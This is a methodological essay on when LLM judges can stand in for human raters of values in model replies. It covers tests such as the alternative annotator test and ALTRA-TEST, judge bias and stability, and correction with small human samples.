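Recommendations for the number of comparisons per text vary widely. In *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025) analysed 101 datasets from several disciplines and found that ten comparisons per text are generally enough. They also advise requiring a scale separation reliability of 0.8 instead of the customary 0.7. *On the Bias and Stability* cites earlier guidance of 12 to 37 comparisons and recommends 41, based on simulations.

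The higher figure, 41, comes from simulations with a stricter aim, which was to find when the spread of the scores and their confidence intervals became accurate. Ten comparisons can be enough to order texts reliably, but measuring the distances between them accurately takes many more. The 41 also depends partly on the number of texts and how much they vary.

That variation makes a large difference. If pairs are random and the choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, the expected reliability is roughly as follows:

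| Variance of the true scores | 10 comparisons per text | 20 comparisons | 40 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 1.59 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The middle row uses the variance that *On the Bias and Stability* takes from a real set of 135 student essays. The top row better matches a set of twenty replies by one model to the same question. In that row, two replies one standard deviation apart would differ by only 0.5, so raters would pick the stronger one 62 per cent of the time, and even 40 comparisons per reply would not be enough to reach 0.8.

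These figures assume independent choices, so they don't apply when a few people make all the comparisons. For a value like benevolence, on which individuals agree so poorly, it is better to collect a few comparisons from each of many people and to repeat some of them to measure how consistent each rater is.

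## When an LLM judge can replace human raters

An LLM judge can replace one rater on a panel, the whole panel, or the raters from a particular group. Good evidence for one of these replacements can provide little support for the others.

Suppose two people's ratings of the same replies correlate at 0.2, as in the study of 19 values in real posts. If their errors are independent, one person's ratings should correlate at about 0.38 with the average of ten other people, while the average of a second panel of ten should reach 0.71. A judge that reaches 0.38 matches the panel's average as well as a typical person does, so it could replace one rater. It couldn't replace the whole panel, and running it ten times would hardly help, because its runs share most of their errors. Even a judge that reached 0.71 might rate replies in ways that religious raters would consider wrong, if the panel included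 few of them.

### Leaving out one person at a time

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a test for the first case, the replacement of one rater. At least three people and the LLM judge the same random sample of items, usually 50 to 100. The researcher then does the following for each person in turn:

1. Leave that person out.
2. For each item, check how well the person's answer matches the answers of the remaining people, and how well the LLM's answer does.
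3. Calculate the share of items on which the LLM matches them at least as well as the person does, and the share on which the person matches them at least as well as the LLM does.
4. Test whether the LLM's share is significantly larger than the person's share minus an allowance, ε, for the lower cost of the LLM.

If it is, the LLM has beaten that person. The LLM passes if it beats at least half of the people after a correction for running several tests at once. Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators such as trained students, and 0.1 for online crowd workers.

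For pairwise choices, the test comes down to simple counts. Suppose Anna, Ben, Carla and an LLM judge each compare the same 100 pairs of replies on benevolence. The three people make the same choice on 65 pairs, and the LLM disagrees with all of them on 9 of those. On each of the other 35 pairs, one person is outvoted:

| Person | Pairs on which the others outvote this person | LLM sides with the other two | p-value with ε = 0.1 |
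|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 5 | 3 | 0.12 |
| Ben | 12 | 9 | 0.01 |
| Carla | 18 | 14 | 0.001 |

On most pairs, the LLM and Anna match Ben and Carla equally well. This happens whenever the LLM and Anna make the same choice, and also whenever Ben and Carla disagree, because either choice then matches exactly one of them. The LLM does better than Anna only on the 3 pairs where it agrees with Ben and Carla and she doesn't, and worse only on the 9 pairs where all three people disagree with it. Those 9 pairs count against it in every comparison, so it is behind Anna (3 to 9), tied with Ben (9 to 9) and ahead of Carla (14 to 9).

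With an ε of 0.1, the LLM can be up to ten pairs in a hundred behind a person and still count as an acceptable replacement. At this setting it beats Ben and Carla, so it passes. With an ε of 0.2 it would beat all three people, and with an ε of 0 it would beat nobody, because even a score of 14 to 9 could easily be luck. When Calderon and colleagues varied ε for four LLMs on real data, nearly every LLM passed on nearly every dataset above 0.3, and nearly every one failed below 0.05. Researchers should therefore choose ε before they see the results.

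The paper recommends comparing judges by the average of each LLM's shares from step 3. In the example this is 0.91, which is less impressive than it sounds because ties count in the LLM's favour. A judge that flipped a coin for every pair would score about 0.68.

Calderon and colleagues tested six LLMs from 2024 on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one LLM passed with some form of prompt. None passed on the tenth, in which experts chose between two conversations with chatbots. Of the ten tasks, this was the most like comparing model replies.

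On a dataset of summaries that people rated from 1 to 5, the small model Mistral-v3 had the best average share, even though its ratings had a correlation of only 0.12 with the human ones. This came from one quality, consistency with the source text. People gave 89 per cent of the summaries a 5 for consistency, and Mistral-v3 was the only LLM that gave 5s nearly as often. Direct ratings of value intensity could have the same problem. If most replies have nothing to do with tradition, a judge that rates everything as neutral will agree with people most of the time. Pairwise choices in random order avoid this because each of the two answers is right about half the time.

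### When the raters differ from item to item

The alternative annotator test needs the same people to judge all the items, but online studies often collect a few comparisons from each of many people. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with a test that ignores who gave which answer. The test draws a random sample of items, with replacement, and three human answers for each item. These answers form one panel, and swapping one of the three for the LLM's answer forms a second. The test then measures agreement within each panel using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement.

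The second panel is allowed to agree slightly less than the first, by default up to a margin of 10 per cent of the human disagreement, or 0.1 × (1 − alpha). The computer repeats the draw several hundred times, and the LLM passes if the loss of agreement stays within the margin in at least 95 per cent of the draws.

For pairwise choices in random order, alpha is about twice the rate of agreement minus one. Anna, Ben and Carla agree on 76.7 per cent of pairs on average, so their alpha is 0.533. Swapping in the LLM lowers it to 0.529, a loss of 0.004, which is within the margin of 0.047. But with 100 pairs the standard error of that loss is about 0.056, too large to show that the true loss is within the margin, so the LLM fails. It would need nearly 500 pairs in the same proportions to pass.

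The paper's finding that about 100 items often suffice doesn't cover the judge in the example, which is only about as good as a person. In the paper's simulations, an LLM that made fewer errors than the people passed 88 per cent of the time with 100 items and 98 per cent with 200. On real data, judges that passed with 300 items typically needed about 111 of them. The simulations also used four possible answers, and Omar and colleagues found that tasks with two need more items. A pairwise study should plan for several hundred pairs unless its judge is clearly better than the raters.

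The paper tested 18 LLMs, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6, on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, LLMs passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset. With the best prompt for each combination, they passed in 95. The 95 is probably a little high, because trying up to five prompts on the same items gives a judge several opportunities to pass by chance.

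Whether a judge passed the test depended more on the task than on the prompt. Every judge passed when rating the sentiment of restaurant reviews, and none passed when rating persuasiveness. For one set of images with known correct labels, 9 combinations of LLM and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and 8 of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is the best evidence that the test picks out good judges, although benevolence has no such labels.

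### Does disagreement lower the bar?

Both tests compare the LLM with people who may themselves be poor raters. If people hardly agree with each other, even a useless judge might do as well as they do.

Calderon and colleagues reply that disagreement usually makes their test harder to pass, because the added noise leaves the comparison undecided. They also concede that an LLM might pass against weak raters. Both are right, for different sample sizes. Noise raises the number of pairs a judge needs, but it doesn't change the allowance ε, which decides the result when there are enough pairs.

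A judge that flips a coin shows how low the bar can go. Suppose it replaces one of three equally good raters. On average, the judge's losses exceed its wins by the raters' rate of agreement minus one half. If two raters agree on 65 per cent of pairs, that is a deficit of 15 pairs in a hundred. Given enough pairs, the coin therefore passes the alternative annotator test whenever the deficit is smaller than ε:

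| Allowance ε | A coin can pass if two raters agree on fewer than |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% of pairs |
| 0.1 | 60% of pairs |
| 0.15 | 65% of pairs |
| 0.2 | 70% of pairs |

The objection is therefore correct for larger values of ε. Calderon and colleagues advise using an ε below 0.1 when agreement is low, annotating more items, and always reporting how well the human raters agree.

The margin in Omar and colleagues' test grows with disagreement between raters, so the test has the same weakness in a milder form. The same reasoning gives a limit of about 57 per cent agreement, or an alpha of 0.13. In their simulations, a random judge began to pass only when alpha was below 0.1. They advise against using the test when alpha is below 0.2, so for pairwise choices, two raters should agree on at least 60 per cent of pairs.

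Many sets of model replies would fall short of this level of agreement even with good raters. For example, if twenty replies by one model to the same question have Bradley-Terry scores with a variance of 0.25, raters who share exactly the same view of benevolence would agree on only about 55 per cent of random pairs, because most of the replies are nearly equal. At that level, a judge that chose at random could eventually qualify to replace them. For student essays with a variance of 1.59, agreement would be about 68 per cent.

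The test pairs should therefore cover the range of differences the study needs to measure, with results for close pairs reported separately. It also helps to test a few deliberately bad judges the same way, such as one that picks at random and one that always picks the longer reply. If either passes, the LLM's pass is weak evidence that it can replace human raters.

### Evidence from tasks close to values

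The most relevant evidence comes from the study that gave ten models dilemmas between two values, such as security and self-direction. Zhang and colleagues had three data science undergraduates rate 150 of the replies, and compared their ratings with those of their judge, GPT-4o, and a second LLM, Qwen3.6-plus. "Similarity" is the score for complying with a value, and "valence" is the score for criticising or defending it:

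| Raters compared | Similarity | Valence |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.760 | 0.763 |
| GPT-4o and one person | 0.748 | 0.735 |
| GPT-4o and Qwen3.6-plus | 0.804 | 0.774 |

The valence score is close to value intensity because it has a direction and a neutral point. GPT-4o agreed with a person almost as well as another person did, which supports using it to replace one rater but not all three. If the errors are independent, GPT-4o's similarity ratings correlate at about 0.86 with the people's shared reading, compared with 0.87 for one person and 0.95 for the average of three.

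Agreement was probably easier to reach in this test than it would be on ordinary replies, because many of the prompts told a model to argue for one side, which produces clear support or clear opposition. The figures are averages over ten values, with only about 30 rated replies for each, so GPT-4o could be much worse on one value than on another. The test also used direct ratings, so the result may differ for comparisons between texts.

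The last row of the table shows that GPT-4o and Qwen3.6-plus agreed with each other at 0.80. If each matched the people's shared reading at 0.86 and otherwise made independent errors, they should have agreed at about 0.74. The difference is small, but it suggests that the two LLMs share something that the people don't.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compared judges with people on more models and harder qualities. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated 2,500 replies by 25 models for responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity, and 151 people rated 300 of those replies. None of these traits is a value in Schwartz's sense, but like values they often have to be inferred from what a reply does.

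Agreement on single replies was lowest for deference and highest for guardedness, which covers caution and refusals. Part of the reason is noise in the human ratings, which limits how well even a perfect judge could do:

| | Deference | Guardedness |
|---|---|---|
| Judges and people, single replies | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| Highest correlation the human noise allows | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| Judges and people, averages for each model | 0.38 | 0.78 |
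| Highest correlation the human noise allows | 0.56 | 0.79 |

The judges came close to the limit on guardedness both times. They fell well short of it on deference for single replies, so noise in the human ratings can't be the whole explanation. The judges also disagreed with each other most about deference, which suggests that the trait was poorly defined. For the other three traits, the correlations between model averages ranged from 0.53 to 0.62.

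All these figures are somewhat inflated, because Contreras chose the 300 replies to include low, medium and high scores from the judges, and a wider range of scores raises correlations.

### Single scores and averages

Judges agreed with people more closely on models' average scores than on single replies because averaging partly cancels out the errors. Suppose one model's replies really are 0.5 points more benevolent than another's, and the judge's error on each reply has a standard deviation of 2 points. The second column below shows how often the judge would put the two models in the right order. The third column shows how often it would do so if it also scored long replies too high, adding 0.6 points to every reply from the less benevolent but wordier model.

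| Replies per model | Right order, random errors only | Right order, with the bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 49% |
| 100 | 96% | 36% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

If a judge's errors are only random, it can be barely better than chance on single replies and still be reliable over a hundred. But if it is biased enough toward one model to reverse the result, more replies only make the wrong result look more certain. A bias that raises both models' scores equally doesn't affect the comparison, but it distorts any estimate of how far either model is from neutral.

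Using several judges doesn't help if they share the bias. In Contreras's study, the judges' average verbosity ratings for the models correlated at 0.87 with the number of words per reply, compared with only 0.44 for people's ratings. Unlike people, the judges apparently made little distinction between a long reply and a needlessly long one.

A subtler bias may have affected responsiveness, the tendency to adapt to users and engage with them. The models also described themselves in a questionnaire, and their self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings of their behaviour but only 0.18 with the human raters'. Controlling for length, formatting and exclamation marks didn't remove the link with the judges. Contreras suggests that training gives LLMs a shared idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like. The evidence is weak, because the difference between the two correlations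 is barely significant (p = 0.04) and was one of five that he could have tested.

If he is right, judges could also overrate the benevolence of any reply that sounds like a good assistant. Agreement among LLMs would not reveal this bias. In one of their checks, Zhang and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.87 between the models' ratings of themselves on a values questionnaire and GPT-4o's ratings of their answers, but that would not reveal it either. Only human judgments can show whether the models and GPT-4o share the bias.

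### Judges that favour their own text or values

Contreras cites earlier studies which found that LLM judges tend to prefer their own text, so he never let a judge rate a model from its own company. This rule removes the most obvious favouritism but creates a smaller problem, because the same judges no longer rate every model. If GPT-5.4 is the strictest of the three judges, OpenAI's models benefit because it never rates them. This affects ten of the 25 models. Researchers can correct for it by estimating each judge's strictness from the replies that all the judges rated.

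They can also measure favouritism directly by letting every judge rate every model. Suppose companies X and Y each supply a judge and a set of replies, and the average benevolence scores are as follows:

| Rater | X's replies | Y's replies | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| X's judge | 6.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Y's judge | 5.4 | 5.2 | 0.2 |
| People | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.3 |

If the judges differed only in strictness, both companies' scores would shift by the same amount and the gap between them wouldn't change. The gaps of 1.0 and 0.2 therefore show that at least one judge treats the two companies' replies differently. We can't tell from the gaps alone which judge is at fault, since X's replies might really be a full point more benevolent. Compared with the human scores, X's judge favours its own company's replies by 0.7 points, and Y's judge by 0.1.

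Comparing a model's replies only with each other would also avoid the problem, but it can't show how that model compares with others.

A judge may also prefer replies that match its own values, whoever wrote them. If an LLM trained to be considerate is asked which of two replies supports power more strongly, it might choose the one it finds more acceptable. Epstein and colleagues found that people do something similar with some values.

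To test for this, a researcher can give the judge the same pairs twice, asking once which reply supports power more and once which supports it less. A judge that picks its favourite reply instead of following the question will choose the same one both times. The researcher needs to ask each question with the replies in both orders, because a judge that always picks the first text would also repeat its choice. The researcher can also have the judge answer as a ruthless executive and then as a charity worker. Its advice to the woman with the watch savings should change with the role, but its ranking of other people's advice by benevolence should stay the same.

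### Stability under small changes

Before comparing a judge with human raters, researchers can check that its verdicts stay consistent under trivial changes to the prompt. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) did this in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* for seven LLMs that rated summaries, conversations, chatbot replies and images. They changed each prompt in three ways, by adding typing errors, adding line breaks, or replacing a few words with synonyms.

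They analysed the ratings with item response theory, the family of models from educational testing to which the Rasch model belongs. It separates the quality of a text from the habits of the judge:

P(score of at least *k*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*α*(*θ* − *β*<sub>k</sub>)))

The quality of the text is *θ*, and *β*<sub>k</sub> is the quality at which the judge has a 50% chance of giving a rating of *k* or higher. The number *α* measures how sharply the judge's ratings respond to quality. Each version of the prompt has its own *α* and *β*, but a text's quality is the same across versions.

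Choi and colleagues tested seven LLM judges against two requirements. Texts with the same rating should vary in quality by about the same amount under every version of the prompt, and at least 70 per cent of the variation in estimated quality should be real rather than error. No judge met both requirements on every criterion. GPT-4o met both for the fluency of summaries, but GPT-4o-mini was about ten times less stable on the same task.

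More detailed instructions usually made judges more stable. When GPT-4o judged how natural conversations were, its instability fell from 0.28 to 0.10 with a detailed prompt, and to 0.01 when it also reasoned step by step. Instability of up to 0.10 is acceptable. But reasoning made Llama-4-Scout less stable when it judged coherence, so each judge needs to be checked separately.

The measure of stability does not detect a shift that affects every rating equally. If a typing error made a judge raise every rating by one point, the same texts would still share a rating, so the measure would not change. The thresholds *β*<sub>k</sub> would reveal the shift, so researchers who care about a neutral point should look at them too. For pairwise comparison, a simpler check is to give the judge the same pairs with a reworded prompt and count how many choices change.

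Choi and colleagues compare judges with human raters only if the judges are stable. Checking stability first makes sense for diagnosing what went wrong, but it could exclude a useful judge such as Gemma-3-4B, which ranked school texts fairly well even though its verdicts on close pairs were unstable.

### Correcting a judge with a small human sample

A biased judge can still be useful if researchers measure the bias. Prediction-powered inference, a method that Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines many judgments by a model with a few by people:

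corrected average = judge's average on all the items + average of (human − judge) on the human sample

Suppose a judge compares 5,000 pairs of replies, one from model X and one from model Y, and rates X's reply as more benevolent in 58 per cent of them. On another 400 random pairs, people choose X's reply 52 per cent of the time and the judge chooses it 59 per cent of the time. The judge favours X by 7 points more than people do, so the corrected figure is 51 per cent. If the judge and people agree on 75 per cent of pairs, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 46 to 56 per cent. This range includes 50 per cent, so X no longer has a clear lead.

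The correction removes an LLM judge's bias whatever its cause, even if every LLM shares it. It can't remove a bias that the human raters also have, and it fails if researchers pick the human sample for convenience instead of at random.

The judge also has to be fairly good for the method to save much work. The simple formula can even do worse than the human sample alone, because it adds the judge's errors to the human ones. A later version of the method gives the judge less weight when it agrees poorly with people. For 400 human choices and 5,000 by the judge, with win rates near 50 per cent, the combined result is about as precise as this many human choices:

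| Agreement between judge and people | Simple correction | Weighted correction |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 270 | 440 |
| 75% | 370 | 520 |
| 85% | 590 | 730 |
| 95% | 1,430 | 1,600 |

When an LLM agrees with people on 75 per cent of pairs, 5,000 of its judgments add only about as much information as 120 more human choices. People often agree with each other on no more than 75 to 85 per cent of pairs, so the main benefit when measuring values will usually be protection against bias rather than a large reduction in human work. Researchers can raise agreement by asking several people about each pair and using the majority answer, but that requires more human choices.

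### Conditions for four uses

An LLM judge is easiest to justify for comparing models, because its errors on individual replies average out. The models should answer the same questions, with at least a few hundred replies each, and the judge should come from a company whose models are not in the comparison. People should rate a random sample of replies for every pair of models, since the judge may be too generous to one model and too harsh to another. If the difference between two models is still clearly above zero after using the human ratings to correct the judge's scores, the judge doesn't have to match people on each reply.

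When researchers track one model over time, the judge's bias toward that model's style matters less, as long as the style stays the same. If a new version writes longer replies, its values could appear to have changed even if they haven't. The judge and its prompt must also stay the same, which is difficult if a company withdraws the judge or updates it without notice. The safest approach is to keep old replies and have the current judge compare them directly with new ones. Successive versions often differ only a little, so the judge must be accurate on close pairs, and the human-rated sample must be large.

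Scores for single replies are much harder to defend. On the value dilemmas, GPT-4o's scores have an estimated correlation of 0.86 with people's shared reading. At that correlation, a reply with an exactly average score could really be anywhere from about the 16th to the 84th percentile. Such scores are good enough to pick out replies for people to read, but not to reach a verdict on one reply, which a panel of people should do in important cases. Researchers who do rely on single scores should first show that the judge can replace a panel on that value, using replies that differ as little as the ones they want to tell apart.

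To represent a group's reading, a judge has to agree with members of that group. Omar and colleagues tested this on conversations that people had rated for safety, using 13 overlapping groups by age, education, gender and race. Four LLMs passed when the test pooled everyone's answers, but only Gemma-3-12B passed in every group. The other three all failed among Latinx raters. Human agreement on this dataset was only 0.20, the recommended minimum, so the failures may partly reflect noise, but the pooled test did not reveal them. A study of how religious readers see tradition in a model's replies therefore needs at least three religious raters for each item used to test the judge. If those raters disagree, a single score would misrepresent them, even if the judge predicts their average well.
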